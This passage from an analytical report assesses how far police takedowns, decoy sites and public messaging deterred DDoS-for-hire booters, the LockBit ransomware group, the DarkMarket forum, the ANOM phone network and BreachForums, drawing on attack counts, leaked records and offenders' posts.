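In the Cambridge data and Netscout's UDP alerts, attacks fell by about as much at Christmas 2021 as they did after the seizures. Only the AmpPot data show completely different patterns in the two winters. Vu and colleagues still think the seizures probably contributed, because all four sources recorded a significant fall in UDP or total attacks in 2022 and only two did in 2021. In Netscout's data, UDP attacks also reached their lowest level after the seizures. But Vu and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper bound on the effect of the police action, since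 Christmas may account for some of the fall.

The usual seasonal correction does not help much here because the study covers two winters and the model has a separate term for each, which leaves few ordinary late Decembers to show what is normal. The analysis of the 2018 seizures has a similar problem. The closure of the Hack Forums section affected the first Christmas in those data, and the vDOS sentencing came just before the second, so the 24 percent fall in attacks after the sentencing might have been a Christmas lull. The evidence that the 2018 seizures reduced attacks is stronger because attacks stayed low until late February, well after the holidays.

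Early counts can mislead even more. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Evidence based policing (of booters)*, a blog post by a Cambridge researcher, reported that the booters' own attack totals were down by about 50 percent on 26 December, twelve days after the first wave. In the longer analysis, the same kind of figures fell by 13 percent.

The second wave came in May, so Christmas cannot have distorted the results. Vu and colleagues found no clear effect. The two sets of sensors showed opposite changes in attack counts, and AmpPot's estimate of a 33 percent fall has a margin of error from a 58 percent fall to a 9 percent rise. Every booter returned within days, so the second wave was unlikely to have much effect, but these data could have missed a moderate one.

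### What the decoys added

The NCA set up its decoy booters before the first wave so that customers of the seized sites would find them when looking for a replacement. People who registered saw a warning, and officers visited a small number of them in person. The decoys drew 7,001 visits in two months. Their busiest day was 30 December 2022, when they had 1,234 visits, about a third as many as all the seized and returned booters from the first wave combined. After about a week they got few visits.

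The decoys' seven thousand visits were few compared with the hundreds of thousands of internet addresses that reached the seized sites, but the decoys were aimed at Britain, and each drew about four times as many visits as a typical seized or returned site. They clearly worked as traps, but it is less clear that they discouraged people. Later, when the decoys openly displayed a police notice, the researchers recorded 7,289 moves to them from seized booters and 6,849 moves from them to seized booters, so many people who saw a police notice seem to have carried on to another site.

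*Taking Down Booters*, a Cambridge post about the study on Light Blue Touchpaper, describes the fear that the next booter might belong to the police as a powerful deterrent. But most customers could not have known about the decoys until the NCA revealed them on 24 March 2023. Attacks fell in December and January and had recovered by February, so any general distrust that the decoys created would have begun too late to explain the fall. Similarly, the Hansa takeover could not frighten buyers until the Dutch police announced it.

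The effect of the warnings on the decoys also can't be separated from that of the rest of the operation. Seizures, arrests, adverts and decoys all began within a few weeks of each other, and the decoys depended on the seizures for visitors. The announcement in March offered a better test because it came between the two waves, but Vu and colleagues did not estimate its effect on attacks separately. Comparing British and foreign attack counts after that date, or setting up new decoys at a time without seizures, would show more than the total number of visits can.

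### How users and operators reacted

Vu and colleagues detected the growing fear of arrest on Hack Forums in 1,704 relevant posts by 714 people over a year. In 2019, users had mostly mocked the British police for lacking skill. One user warned others to stay away from the NCA's fake sites, but added that the criminals would keep making plenty of money. This fits restrictive deterrence, because the user was advising others on which sites to use and expected the business to continue.

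NCA officers posted on Hack Forums, and their posts prompted many of the discussions there about the agency. Much of the talk about the FBI after the first wave had nothing to do with booters. The forum had banned booter adverts years earlier and was turning towards scams and get-rich-quick schemes, so its users may no longer have been typical booter customers.

The seized booters' Telegram channels provide more direct evidence about the market than attack counts do. In the two months after the first wave, messages there fell from about 1,000 to 300 a week, and replies from subscribers fell by half, although the operators kept posting. The second wave had little further effect on replies.

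Of the 23 booters that did not return after the first wave, two announced they were giving up. One operator offered the site's source code for sale and another looked for freelance programming work. The rest disappeared without explanation. A message in one of their channels the day after the seizures described the income as risky and unsustainable and warned of more police action. Fear therefore drove out at least some sellers, though several other booters had left the market a few weeks before the operation for unknown reasons.

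An earlier case shows that a direct message can have the same effect. *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing* describes a former booter provider who said that an email from US police had made him quit. He had not minded being watched in general, but the email showed him that someone was watching him in particular. He thought young people would take such a warning as a second chance.

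### Operation PowerOFF since 2024

Operation PowerOFF is the continuing international campaign against booters. In November 2024, German police arrested two people and seized a popular site that reviewed booters, which removed one of the few places where customers could check a seller's claims. In December 2024, police closed 27 booters, arrested three operators and identified 300 users for further action. Polish police arrested four more people in 2025 for allegedly running six services, some of which charged as little as €10.

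The campaign then targeted customers on a much larger scale. In the week of 13 April 2026, police in 21 countries sent more than 75,000 warning emails and letters to people they had identified as users, according to a Europol statement quoted in Security Affairs' *Operation PowerOFF*. They also took down 53 domains, carried out 25 searches and arrested four people. Security Affairs reports that police had uncovered three million accounts. If each warning went to the holder of a different account, police contacted the holders of about one account in 40, although many people probably had several accounts or never bought an attack.

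In the American part of the operation, US agencies and the Dutch police ran new search adverts. The U.S. Justice Department's *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown* says the adverts are meant to deter people who search for booters in the United States and around the world. It reports more than 100 domain seizures in the past four years but gives no attack counts.

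Police could use warnings on this scale to answer questions that the earlier operations left open. They know whom they contacted, and they hold the records of many seized booters. If they sent letters to a random half of the identified users first and to the rest some months later, they could compare how often each group appeared in the records of the next booter they seized. Because police sent every warning in the same week as 53 seizures, the effect of the letters is as hard to isolate as that of the decoys.

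In September 2026, the FBI seized NightmareStresser, which claimed to be the longest-running DDoS-for-hire service. *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (Greig, 2026) reports an estimate of more than 550,000 users. It mentions hundreds of attacks since 2022, while *FBI takes down one of the longest-running DDoS-for-hire services* (Markovic, 2026) puts the number in the hundreds of thousands. The Justice Department had already seized one of the service's domains in 2022, but it stayed in business for almost four more years.

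## The LockBit ransomware takedown: what the police messaging did

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files, and many ransomware groups also steal the files and threaten to publish them. These groups have more to lose from a takedown than a booter, which can reopen within hours of losing its domain name by using a similar one. A ransomware group needs skilled criminals to work with it and victims to believe its promises. In February 2024, police took over the systems of LockBit, then the largest ransomware group, and spent much of the year exposing and mocking it. LockBit was back online within five days, but over the next 14 months it had fewer partners and earned far less. It is hard to tell how much of that damage came from the messages, because the authorities also seized servers, made arrests and imposed sanctions.

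### Who has to trust a ransomware group

LockBit rented its ransomware to affiliates, who broke into victims' networks and negotiated the ransoms. According to Trend Micro's *Unveiling the Fallout*, LockBit took 20 percent of each ransom and the affiliates kept the rest.

Affiliates had to trust the operators to protect their identities. They used a LockBit website, the control panel, to build their attacks, and it stored their usernames and their chats with victims. Anyone who got into the panel could read both.

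Affiliates also had to trust the operators when it came to ransom payments. In most ransomware schemes, the victim pays the operators, who could keep the affiliate's share. Gray, Manatova and colleagues, in *From Lamborghinis to Ladas*, explain that LockBit attracted affiliates by instead letting them collect the ransom and then pass on the operators' 20 percent. But only LockBit's administrator could supply the decryptor, the program that restores the files. After a victim paid, the affiliate still had to wait for the administrator to come online and send one that worked.

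Victims had to believe that the decryptor would work and that LockBit would delete the stolen data. They could test the decryptor, because LockBit would decrypt a few files for free, but they had no way to check that the data had been deleted. In Akerlof's used-car market, a buyer eventually learns whether the car is a lemon, but a company that pays to have its data deleted may never find out whether it was. The promise to delete is still valuable. *What To Do Against Ransomware?*, by Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues, cites earlier research in which victims were willing to pay 5.5 times as much when the attackers had also stolen data.

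### Operation Cronos, from February to October 2024

On the evening of 19 February 2024, LockBit's dark web sites stopped working. An hour later they came back with a notice that Britain's National Crime Agency controlled them. Through an investigation called Operation Cronos, the agency and its partners had obtained LockBit's control panel, its software's source code and more than 1,000 decryption keys, according to the agency's *International investigation disrupts the world's most harmful cyber crime group*. They also froze over 200 cryptocurrency accounts, and police arrested two people in Poland and Ukraine.

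The next day, police reopened LockBit's leak site, where the group used to publish the data of victims who refused to pay. LockBit had listed each victim in a box with a countdown to publication, and police kept this design, using the boxes and timers for their own announcements. Global Initiative's *The LockBit takedown* describes similar countdowns in the agency's tweets. According to Axios' *Dealing a lasting blow to a ransomware ring* (2025), an FBI official later said the aim was to make LockBit "radioactive".

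Affiliates who logged in to the control panel found a personal message saying that police had taken over and might be in touch. Police also published the affiliates' usernames. Most were common first names that their owners probably didn't use elsewhere, so the list itself exposed few people. But police published screenshots of the panel too, which showed that police could read affiliates' private negotiations.

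Police aimed another announcement at victims, revealing that LockBit's servers still held data from companies that had paid to have it deleted. In October, police added that LockBit's system had not recorded any deletions since 2022.

Police promised to reveal the identity of LockBitSupp, the group's leader, when the last countdown of the week ended. He had offered $10 million to anyone who could identify him, and he responded by doubling the reward. When the timer ran out, police gave no name and only hinted that he had been talking to them. Some forum users thought he had called the police's bluff.

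Intel 471's *Assessing the Disruptions of Ransomware Gangs* describes how police put the seized LockBit site back online on 5 May with new countdowns. Two days later, they identified LockBitSupp as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian. Britain, the United States and Australia sanctioned him. The US also charged him and offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction. He had earlier offered the same sum to anyone who could reveal his name.

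The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* included details likely to embarrass LockBit's leader in front of his partners. Up to 114 affiliates had paid thousands to join and never received a ransom. Some victims had paid for decryptors that failed. After an attack on a children's hospital in December 2022, LockBit apologised and said it had expelled the affiliate responsible. But the affiliate stayed, built 127 more attacks and collected several ransoms.

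On 1 October, police used the site again to announce four arrests. Sophos' *Operation Cronos continues* lists an alleged LockBit developer arrested on holiday outside Russia, two people in Britain, and the owner of a hosting company in Spain. Police also identified one affiliate as a senior member of Evil Corp, a Russian crime group under US sanctions since 2019. LockBit had publicly denied working with Evil Corp. Paying such an affiliate could be illegal for a US company.

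| What police published | Audience | Belief it attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Login messages, usernames and screenshots | Affiliates | LockBit can keep our identities secret |
| Data from victims who had paid | Victims | Paying gets our data deleted |
| Failed decryptors | Victims | Paying gets our files back |
| Hint that the leader talked to police | Affiliates | The leader is on our side |
| 114 affiliates with no income | Possible recruits | Joining LockBit pays |
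| Khoroshev's name and the sanctions | Affiliates and victims | The leader is out of reach, and paying him is legal |
| The link to Evil Corp | Affiliates and victims | LockBit is honest about whom it works with |

The police backed most of these messages with evidence from LockBit's own systems, so its leader could not easily deny them. They gave almost no evidence for their hint that he was an informant, but it may still have been among the most effective messages, because it made affiliates suspicious of the only person who could supply the decryptors.

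### How other criminals reacted

Trend Micro followed forums and chat channels for two weeks after the takeover. Some users enjoyed LockBit's humiliation, and some praised the British agency's sense of humour. Others expected the group to return under a new name. Within an hour of the hint about LockBitSupp, Telegram users were repeating a rumour that he was "a snitch".

On 24 February, LockBit opened a new leak site and listed the FBI as its first supposed victim. Some users suspected that police ran this site too, much as darknet buyers had suspected Dream Market after the Hansa takeover. At least some of the distrust spread beyond LockBit. One seller of access to hacked networks refused to deal with anyone from the group. Rival groups wanted to know how police had got in, and an operator of the Snatch ransomware group warned that they were all at risk.

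But LockBitSupp's reputation was already suffering. Two major forums, exploit.in and XSS, had banned him shortly before the takeover. Intel 471's *What lies ahead after LockBit's disruption* says the ban followed a payment dispute with someone who had sold access to a hacked network. Axios cites the ban as evidence that the police strategy had worked, but the police did not cause that dispute. The access seller who shunned LockBit may also have been reacting to it.

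The ban probably made the police messages more effective, because LockBitSupp could not answer them on the two forums where many potential partners would look for his side of the story. A leader still in good standing on those forums might have limited the damage.

### Did two thirds of the affiliates leave?

The National Crime Agency counted 194 affiliates before the takeover and 69 active ones afterwards, an apparent loss of 64 percent in less than three months. The agency had an interest in showing a large drop, since it had run the operation and was still trying to discredit LockBit when it published the figures.

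The two numbers cover slightly different groups. The first includes all 194 people the agency identified as using LockBit's services up to February 2024, of whom only 148 had built an attack. The second includes only affiliates who had been active since then.

LockBit also removed affiliates itself. Trend Micro reports that soon after the takeover, LockBitSupp searched the panel for infiltrators and deleted affiliates who had never brought in a ransom. By the agency's count, there may have been 114 of these. Deleting them all would have left 80 affiliates, 11 more than the 69 active in May. The number of affiliates could therefore have fallen to 69 even if few successful ones chose to leave.

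The police messages may still have mattered. LockBitSupp was looking for infiltrators because police had just shown that they had been inside his systems. He also began to demand a deposit from new affiliates. Franklin and colleagues had predicted that people in a market would respond to attacks on trust by making it harder to enter. But the number of affiliates exaggerates how much capacity LockBit lost if the successful ones stayed, and understates it if they left and less skilled people replaced them. The agency thought the remaining attackers were less sophisticated, which points to the second possibility.

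### How much of the comeback was real

LockBit's new leak site soon looked busy, but most of the attacks it listed were old. Trend Micro checked 95 victims listed there after the takeover and found that more than two thirds had been attacked before it. LockBit had changed the dates on some files to make them look recent. Other victims had already appeared on rival groups' sites. Seven entries vanished before anyone could date the attacks, and LockBit had published no data for another 14. If those categories don't overlap, at most about ten entries came from attacks that Trend Micro could place after the takeover.

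Trend Micro had worked with the police, and its analysis of LockBit's software appeared on the seized site, so it is not a neutral observer. But anyone can compare the old and new lists, and independent researchers also found a decline. Pa, Sekine and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Analysis of LockBit 3.0's Extortion Lifecycle*, checked the leak site every six hours for 532 days, until December 2024. LockBit restored its services quickly after each police action, but the number of new victims stayed lower. Since LockBit was padding its list, the true decline was probably larger than the decline in listings.

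The National Crime Agency reported that monthly LockBit attacks in Britain had fallen 73 percent by May 2024. In February 2025, the head of its cybercrime unit said that it knew of no British LockBit attack in more than four months, according to Computer Weekly's *A landscape forever altered?* (2025). But in the same article, an analyst at the security company Huntress said he had seen LockBit attack governments and hospitals since the takeover, and that his company was starting to see the new version, LockBit 4.0, in use.

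### What LockBit's own records showed

On 7 May 2025, exactly a year after police named Khoroshev, an unknown hacker broke into LockBit's new control panel, published its database and left a message telling the group not to commit crimes. Gray and colleagues used the records, which cover 18 December 2024 to 29 April 2025, to assess how well LockBit was really doing.

LockBit advertised to would-be affiliates with the promise of a Lamborghini. It charged them $777 to join, where earlier affiliates had paid thousands, and no longer vetted them. LockBit's system created 3,693 payment addresses for people who followed an invitation, but only 72 of these led to a registered account. A seller who loses a good reputation has to charge less, as the sellers from Evolution found on Agora, and LockBit seems to have had to do the same with its affiliates.

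Gray and colleagues report that the rate at which LockBit turned attacks into payments fell from 54 percent before Operation Cronos to 11.5 percent afterwards. This comparison is misleading because the two figures measure different things. Of the affiliates who had built an attack, 54 percent may have received at least one ransom, whereas 11.5 percent is the share of successful attacks that ended in a payment. The numbers in both sources allow a fairer comparison.

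| | Before the takeover | Leaked panel |
|---|---|---|
| Period | June 2022–February 2024 | December 2024–April 2025 |
| Affiliate accounts | 194 | 75 |
| Affiliates who built an attack | 148 | 54 |
| Affiliates who received a ransom | Up to 80 | 10 |
| Share of all accounts | 41% | 13% |
| Share of those who built an attack | 54% | 19% |
| Attack programs built per month | About 350 | About 270 |

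Even this exaggerates the decline, because the later affiliates had much less time to succeed. Suppose that affiliates before the takeover had been members for ten months on average, which roughly fits their joining dates. If 41 percent had received a ransom by then, about 5 percent of those not yet paid were getting their first ransom each month. At that rate, 10 percent of new affiliates would have been paid after two months and 19 percent after four. The actual figure of 13 percent falls between the two, so the share of successful affiliates doesn't show that LockBit had become worse at extortion.

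The ransom payments are more convincing evidence. Gray and colleagues traced 18 ransoms worth $2.46 million in total. One payment of about $2.1 million made up most of that, and the other 17 averaged only about $20,000. *Inside LockBit* (2025), another study of the leaked panel, cites an estimate by the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis that LockBit's revenue had already fallen by almost 80 percent after the police operation. Another large ransom would have raised the four-month total considerably, but it would not have returned LockBit to its position in 2023, when it earned more than any other ransomware group.

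After the takedown, affiliates were still building attack programs at more than three quarters of the previous monthly rate. By that measure alone, LockBit appeared to have largely recovered.

The leak exposed LockBit's affiliates for the second time in 15 months and undermined any claim that the new panel was secure. LockBitSupp insisted that the hacker had reached only an unimportant "lite" version. The leaked records end five months before the group released LockBit 5.0 in September 2025, so they cannot show whether the new version brought back better affiliates or larger ransoms.

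### Would LockBit have declined anyway?

Ransomware groups often disappear without police intervention. Meurs and colleagues compared 17 interventions against groups that were still active. Eight groups continued, seven stopped and two changed their names. The researchers found the number that stopped statistically significant, but they tested it against an unrealistic baseline in which no group would have stopped. They cite an estimate that the average type of ransomware lasted only 70 days in 2022. Without similar groups that police left alone to compare, nobody can say how many of the seven would have closed anyway.

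Their data on Operation Cronos end after two weeks, too early to judge it, but they also cover BlackCat (also known as ALPHV), the closest thing to a comparison case. In December 2023, police seized BlackCat's leak site and released a decryptor, without a long campaign of exposure like the one against LockBit. BlackCat had listed 687 victims from its start in November 2021 until that operation, about 27 a month. It listed 64 more by early March 2024, about 25 a month. LockBit's monthly average from the takeover to September, by contrast, was well below its old level, according to Sophos, despite a surge in listings after the police announcements in May.

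This suggests that exposing LockBit had an effect that seizing BlackCat's site did not. But the comparison covers only two groups, and police had penetrated LockBit's systems deeply. The seizure could also have cut short recent growth at BlackCat that its two-year average doesn't show.

BlackCat then destroyed its own reputation. In early March 2024, its operators apparently kept a $22 million ransom from the American company Change Healthcare instead of giving the affiliate a share. They put up a fake police seizure notice and vanished. Meurs and colleagues describe this type of exit scam, in which operators keep their affiliates' money by pretending that police have caught them. Police publicity makes that excuse easier to believe.

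BlackCat's collapse two weeks after the LockBit takeover gave affiliates another reason to distrust ransomware operators. Some of the caution that observers attributed to Operation Cronos may therefore have been a reaction to BlackCat.

Yet BlackCat's troubles also provide some evidence that LockBit had lost its appeal. When police disrupted BlackCat in December 2023, LockBitSupp invited its affiliates to join him, and 20 new affiliates registered with LockBit that month, about twice the usual number. BlackCat disappeared in March 2024, leaving its affiliates in need of a new partner, so LockBit should have gained even more of them if its reputation had been intact. Instead, it had only 69 active affiliates in May. LockBit's new deposit may have deterred some, but fear of a group that police had infiltrated is at least as likely an explanation.

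The National Crime Agency accepted that many LockBit affiliates had probably moved to other groups. S-RM (2025), a consultancy, says that Akira, Play and RansomHub quickly took over LockBit's share of the market while attacks continued to increase. Operation Cronos may even have encouraged this displacement by attacking one brand, because warning affiliates that LockBit couldn't protect them gave them a reason to leave the group but not necessarily to give up crime.

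### Did victims pay less?

In *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, Smeets, MacColl and colleagues separate the effect on one group from the effect on ransomware as a whole. The number of victims on leak sites is a poor measure of the overall effect, because groups mostly list victims who haven't paid. If criminals attack 1,000 companies and 60 percent pay, they can list the other 400. If the share that pays falls to 30 percent, they can list 700, which is 75 percent more, even though they attacked the same number of companies and half as many paid.

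Payments are a better measure. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime office, totals the ransoms reported by American financial institutions, and the Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026) summarises the results. Chainalysis, which sells blockchain analysis to police and companies, estimates the worldwide total from cryptocurrency transactions and publishes the share of victims who pay. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives Chainalysis's latest figures.

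| Year | FinCEN total | Chainalysis total | Victims who paid (Chainalysis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About $620 million | – | 79% |
| 2023 | $1.1 billion | – | 72% |
| 2024 | $734 million | $892 million | 64% |
| 2025 | – | $820 million | 29% |

FinCEN's total for ransomware payments fell by a third in 2024, and the Atlanta Fed says that police action against LockBit and BlackCat may be the reason. The number of reported incidents barely changed, so the average payment must also have fallen by roughly a third. This could be because the two groups' most capable affiliates dropped out, or because they spent time looking for a new group. But the 2023 total was exceptionally high, and the 2024 total was still higher than that of 2022.

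In October 2024, the National Crime Agency said that ransomware revenue had risen that year, though Sophos thought police action had limited the increase. The final figures showed a fall. The 2025 estimate may also be revised. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* (2026) reports that it could reach or pass $900 million as analysts identify more payments, which would erase the apparent decline from 2024.

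If the proof that LockBit kept stolen data had persuaded many victims not to pay, the share who paid should have dropped soon after February 2024. It fell by eight percentage points that year, but it had fallen by seven the year before. The larger drop came in 2025, when LockBit was already a minor group. Companies might have needed time to learn from the proof, or lawyers and negotiators might have spread the news gradually, but better backups or less capable attackers could explain the 2025 drop just as well.

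The sanctions complicate matters further, because after May 2024 American and British companies risked breaking the law if they paid LockBit, whether or not they believed its promises. That gave affiliates a reason to choose another group, or at least to attack companies elsewhere. Sophos found that the American and British share of LockBit's listed victims hardly changed, but so many of those listings were false that the share is weak evidence of whom affiliates really attacked.

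A year after the takeover, Paul Foster, who leads the National Crime Agency's cybercrime unit, told Computer Weekly that the threat from ransomware had "plateaued, but not decreased", after rising quickly before the operation. He credited Operation Cronos, other police operations and greater awareness among companies. This assessment may have been optimistic, since leak sites listed 80 percent more victims in January 2025 than a year earlier, according to the same article. For the reason above, though, part of that increase could be due to more victims refusing to pay.

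### The same style in Operation Endgame

Three weeks after they named Khoroshev, police from several countries began Operation Endgame, a campaign against the malicious software that criminals use to get into networks before they deploy ransomware. They borrowed much of the style of Operation Cronos. On the campaign's website, they taunted suspects with countdowns and short animated videos, and invited them to get in touch. In 2025, police arrested some customers of Smokeloader, one of the services they had disrupted, and questioned others. They had traced these customers through a seized database.

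Mockery may achieve less here. Trend Micro notes that two earlier targets of this type, Emotet and Qakbot, came back a few months after successful takedowns. Customers can see whether such software gets them into a network, so they may return to a discredited seller whose product works. In ransomware, by contrast, an affiliate depends on the operator until the victim has paid and received a decryptor, so the operator's reputation matters more.

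RUSI's *Measuring Offensive Cyber Effects with Brand Monitoring* proposes a way to find out whether the videos changed anyone's mind, which counts of seized servers and arrests can't show. Analysts would first look for shock in the group's own channels, then for arguments and departures among its members, and finally for a loss of confidence among victims and other criminals. The proposal contains no measurements, and the method would have trouble separating the effect of a video from that of a server seizure on the same day. Police could make the effects easier to separate by releasing a video about a service several weeks before or after they seize its servers.

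## Infiltrated forums and phone networks: case reports, offenders' accounts and legal limits

The police who exposed the criminal group LockBit had broken into its systems. In two other cases, the FBI ran a service that criminals used: the card-fraud forum DarkMarket from 2006 to 2008, and the encrypted phone network ANOM from 2019 to 2021. For these operations, researchers lack the kind of sales records or attack counts that they have for drug markets and booters. The evidence on deterrence comes from police statements, interviews and offenders' posts, and it suggests that most people changed where and how they did business rather than stopping. Courts have mostly accepted the evidence from ANOM, but some legal objections remain unanswered.

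### DarkMarket, the forum the FBI ran from Pittsburgh

DarkMarket's members traded stolen card numbers, bank logins and equipment for making fake cards. In 2005, the FBI agent J. Keith Mularski began visiting forums like it, posing as a Polish spammer called "Master Splyntr". According to KUNC's *The FBI Agent Who Became a Black Market Mogul* (2011), he got an anti-spam organisation to list the name, so that anyone who searched for it would find a notorious criminal. In Mills's *FBI Agent Reflects On Cybercriminal Role*, he said this meant he did not have to commit crimes to prove himself. When people asked him to send spam, he turned down small customers as too small and told big ones he had no time.

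DarkMarket was then feuding with a rival forum, CardersMarket, which kept knocking it offline. Mularski told DarkMarket's administrator, JiLsi, that he could protect the site on his own servers. JiLsi agreed to move it one Saturday night in October 2006, during another attack.

Max Butler, the hacker who ran CardersMarket, nearly ended the operation. He broke into DarkMarket's server, traced Master Splyntr's login to the Pittsburgh office where Mularski's unit worked, and told everyone that the new administrator was an FBI agent. But Butler had an obvious motive to lie, and members constantly accused each other of being police. ITBusiness.ca's *Undercover FBI agent infiltrates identity theft ring* reports that Mularski offered to give the site back and asked what police agency would do that. The other administrators let him stay for two more years.

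General suspicion therefore protected the real agent, because members couldn't tell a true accusation from the many false ones. This complicates the case for spreading distrust, since an undercover officer may hide more easily in a market full of rumours about police, but its members may also have learned to ignore those rumours and keep trading.

As administrator, Mularski could read members' messages, see who logged in, and decide whom to admit. *Cybercrime Supersite 'DarkMarket' Was FBI Sting, Documents Confirm* (Poulsen, 2008) reports that the FBI compiled files on members' internet addresses and activities. In some cases, it matched these to records from E-Gold, a digital payment service. Police in several countries arrested the other administrators one by one, until only Mularski was left.

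Mularski closed the forum in October 2008, blaming the police attention that another administrator, Cha0, had attracted. The FBI had not planned to reveal his identity, but a German radio reporter found his name in court documents, and Wired published the story on 13 October. Three days later, the FBI (2008) announced 56 arrests. Interviews with Mularski give the total as 59 or 60. The forum had more than 2,500 registered members at its peak, so 56 arrests is about one for every 45 accounts.

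For two days, some members assumed the story was a hoax and wrote to Mularski to check that he was all right. One man who had escaped a police raid swore at him, but gave himself up a week later after Mularski urged him to. Lord Cyric, a former administrator in Canada, told Poulsen that he wasn't worried about being arrested himself, because Canadian police were slow to pursue people who stayed away from drugs and card-skimming devices.

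By 2011, KUNC described the trade in stolen cards as fractured again, with other sites still in business. *Why forums?*, a study of data from DarkMarket, CardersMarket and an earlier forum called ShadowCrew, examined why card thieves kept returning to forums that police had repeatedly infiltrated. It concluded that forums give traders rules, contacts and ways of checking both each other and the goods. A trader who leaves for fear of police loses all of these and may then be easier to cheat.

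### ANOM, a phone network built for criminals by the FBI

In 2018, the FBI shut down Phantom Secure, a Canadian company that sold encrypted phones to criminals. Corder, Perry and Spagat report that agents noticed its customers moving to other networks and decided to create one of their own. According to American University's *Operation Trojan Shield*, the FBI recruited an informant who had worked for Phantom Secure and used well-known criminals, who did not know the FBI was behind the new phones, to make them popular. The phones then spread through personal recommendations.

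ANOM, the FBI's encrypted phone platform, gained customers when police shut down its competitors. *FBI's Encrypted Phone Platform Infiltrated Hundreds of Criminal Syndicates*, a statement from the U.S. Attorney's Office in San Diego, says that demand rose after European police dismantled the EncroChat network in July 2020 and grew "exponentially" after the Sky Global takedown in March 2021. One distributor, Aurangzeb Ayub, who had already been in prison in Dubai for selling such phones, contrasted ANOM with these two failed networks in his sales pitch. The takedowns seem to have led criminals to distrust particular brands and switch to another, much as AlphaBay's users had moved to Hansa, which police were also secretly running.

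Each phone sent a hidden copy of every message to a server in a third country, which passed the copies on to the FBI. Agents collected 27 million messages in 45 languages from about 12,000 phones. 404 Media's *Cocaine in Private Jets and Sex Toys* describes some of what they found, such as a trafficker who hid drugs in a racing boat and entered a tournament to blend in. Users wrote openly because they believed the phones were secure.

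The FBI shut ANOM down on 7 June 2021 and revealed the operation the next day. Over two days, more than 9,000 officers searched over 700 places and made more than 500 arrests. The acting U.S. attorney said the aim of the announcement was to "shatter any confidence" in the encrypted phone industry. Unlike the exposure of DarkMarket, the announcement was a planned attempt to spread distrust to services that police had not touched.

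By February 2025, the investigation had led to about 1,200 arrests, according to *All Extradited Distributors of ANOM Hardened Encrypted Devices Plead Guilty*, from the same office. That is about one arrest for every ten phones. That ratio is only a rough guide to the risk, since some of those arrested may not have owned a phone. But it is far higher than for DarkMarket or any of the drug markets, and would have given criminals who knew about it good reason to be afraid.

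Later networks were smaller than EncroChat, which had about 60,000 users when police broke into it. Ghost, which police took down in September 2024, had several thousand, and Matrix, which they took down that December, had about 8,000. Announcing the Ghost operation, Europol said criminals were turning to less established or custom-built tools and to popular messaging apps. This fits a loss of confidence in specialised phones, but it would also have happened if police had only closed the largest suppliers. If former customers moved to ordinary apps, police may have destroyed a market without reducing secret communication between criminals.

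### From RaidForums to BreachForums

Members of forums for stolen data now suspect a police trap almost every time a site reopens. RaidForums, which opened in 2015, was one of the largest such forums in English. Its successor, BreachForums, has closed and changed management several times.

| Date | What happened | Why members suspected police |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | British police arrested RaidForums' founder in January, but US authorities did not announce the seizure until April | In the meantime, the site showed a login page that let nobody in, as if to collect passwords |
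| March 2023 | The FBI arrested Conor Fitzpatrick, who had opened BreachForums a year earlier | The remaining administrator noticed a login to an old server after the arrest |
| May 2024 | The FBI seized a second BreachForums, which had opened in June 2023 | The forum was back within two weeks, at an address the FBI had just seized |
| Summer 2025 | French police arrested suspected administrators, and the forum reappeared | A message in the name of ShinyHunters, a hacking group that had helped run it, called the new site a police trap |
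| October 2025 | US and French authorities seized another BreachForums address | Members had by then heard for two months that police ran the site |

The events of March 2023 are the best evidence here that suspicion alone can close a site. The remaining administrator of BreachForums, known as Baphomet, at first planned to keep it running. After he saw the unexplained login, he concluded that police might have access to Fitzpatrick's computer, and he shut the forum down before police had seized it. But the forum reopened only about three months later, with Baphomet's help.

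In 2006, DarkMarket's members dismissed a true warning. The 2025 warning that BreachForums was a trap came without proof, but it was plausible because the FBI and others had run such traps before. Such suspicion has limits, since enough people still thought the BreachForums name worth reviving that the forum repeatedly reopened.

Gibson (2026) reports in *Darknet forums fragment as observed breach activity rises* that by November 2026, several revivals of BreachForums were competing with clones and other platforms. The following month, a rival forum published data from one of the revivals. Have I Been Pwned's *BreachForums (2026) Data Breach* counts 711,000 email addresses, but these include the addresses of people whose details appeared in posts and private messages, some of whom may be victims. The leak also contained usernames and private messages, which police can now use without infiltrating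 the forum.

*BreachForums cybercrime site hacked, attackers leak 711,000 email addresses* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes the leak as part of a battle for prestige between BreachForums and a competitor called Breached. *BreachForums leak was copied on handover day in August* (Paganini, 2026) cites a report that someone copied the data on 11 August, the day a new administrator took over. If so, members kept using the forum for more than three months without knowing that an outsider might have their messages. Leaks like this make it hard to say how much of the distrust on these forums comes from the police.

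Crimenetwork also came back quickly. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office announced its closure in December 2024 and described it as the largest German-language underground market, with more than 100,000 users. A new version reportedly opened within days, and police seized it in May 2026. The quick return shows that someone still thought the brand was valuable, but not how many customers trusted it again. The best test of that trust would be to compare sales and active accounts before the first closure with those in the following months. Police presumably now hold the records of both versions.

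### What offenders say about crackdowns

*Like aspirin for arthritis* (Décary-Hétu, Faubert and colleagues, 2023) examines how dark web users described their reactions to police action in forum posts. The posts followed two operations, one of which closed DeepDotWeb, a site that published news and reviews of darknet markets. The researchers looked for themes in the posts and did not count sales or test a hypothesis. The title compares crackdowns to a drug that temporarily relieves a condition without curing it.

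Users said the operations affected them psychologically and practically, but described the deterrent effect as minor and conditional. Most said they had moved to other sites or changed their methods. Décary-Hétu and colleagues propose that the effect of a crackdown depends on how far the crime takes place online and how opportunistic it is. Someone who buys drugs online only because it is convenient has less reason to put up with new risks than someone whose income depends on it. This would fit the evidence from booters, where casual visitors left much more readily than heavy users.

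The researchers recommend focused deterrence, in which police identify the most important offenders and contact them directly, but note that it is largely untested online. The former booter provider who quit after an email from US police is a single encouraging example.

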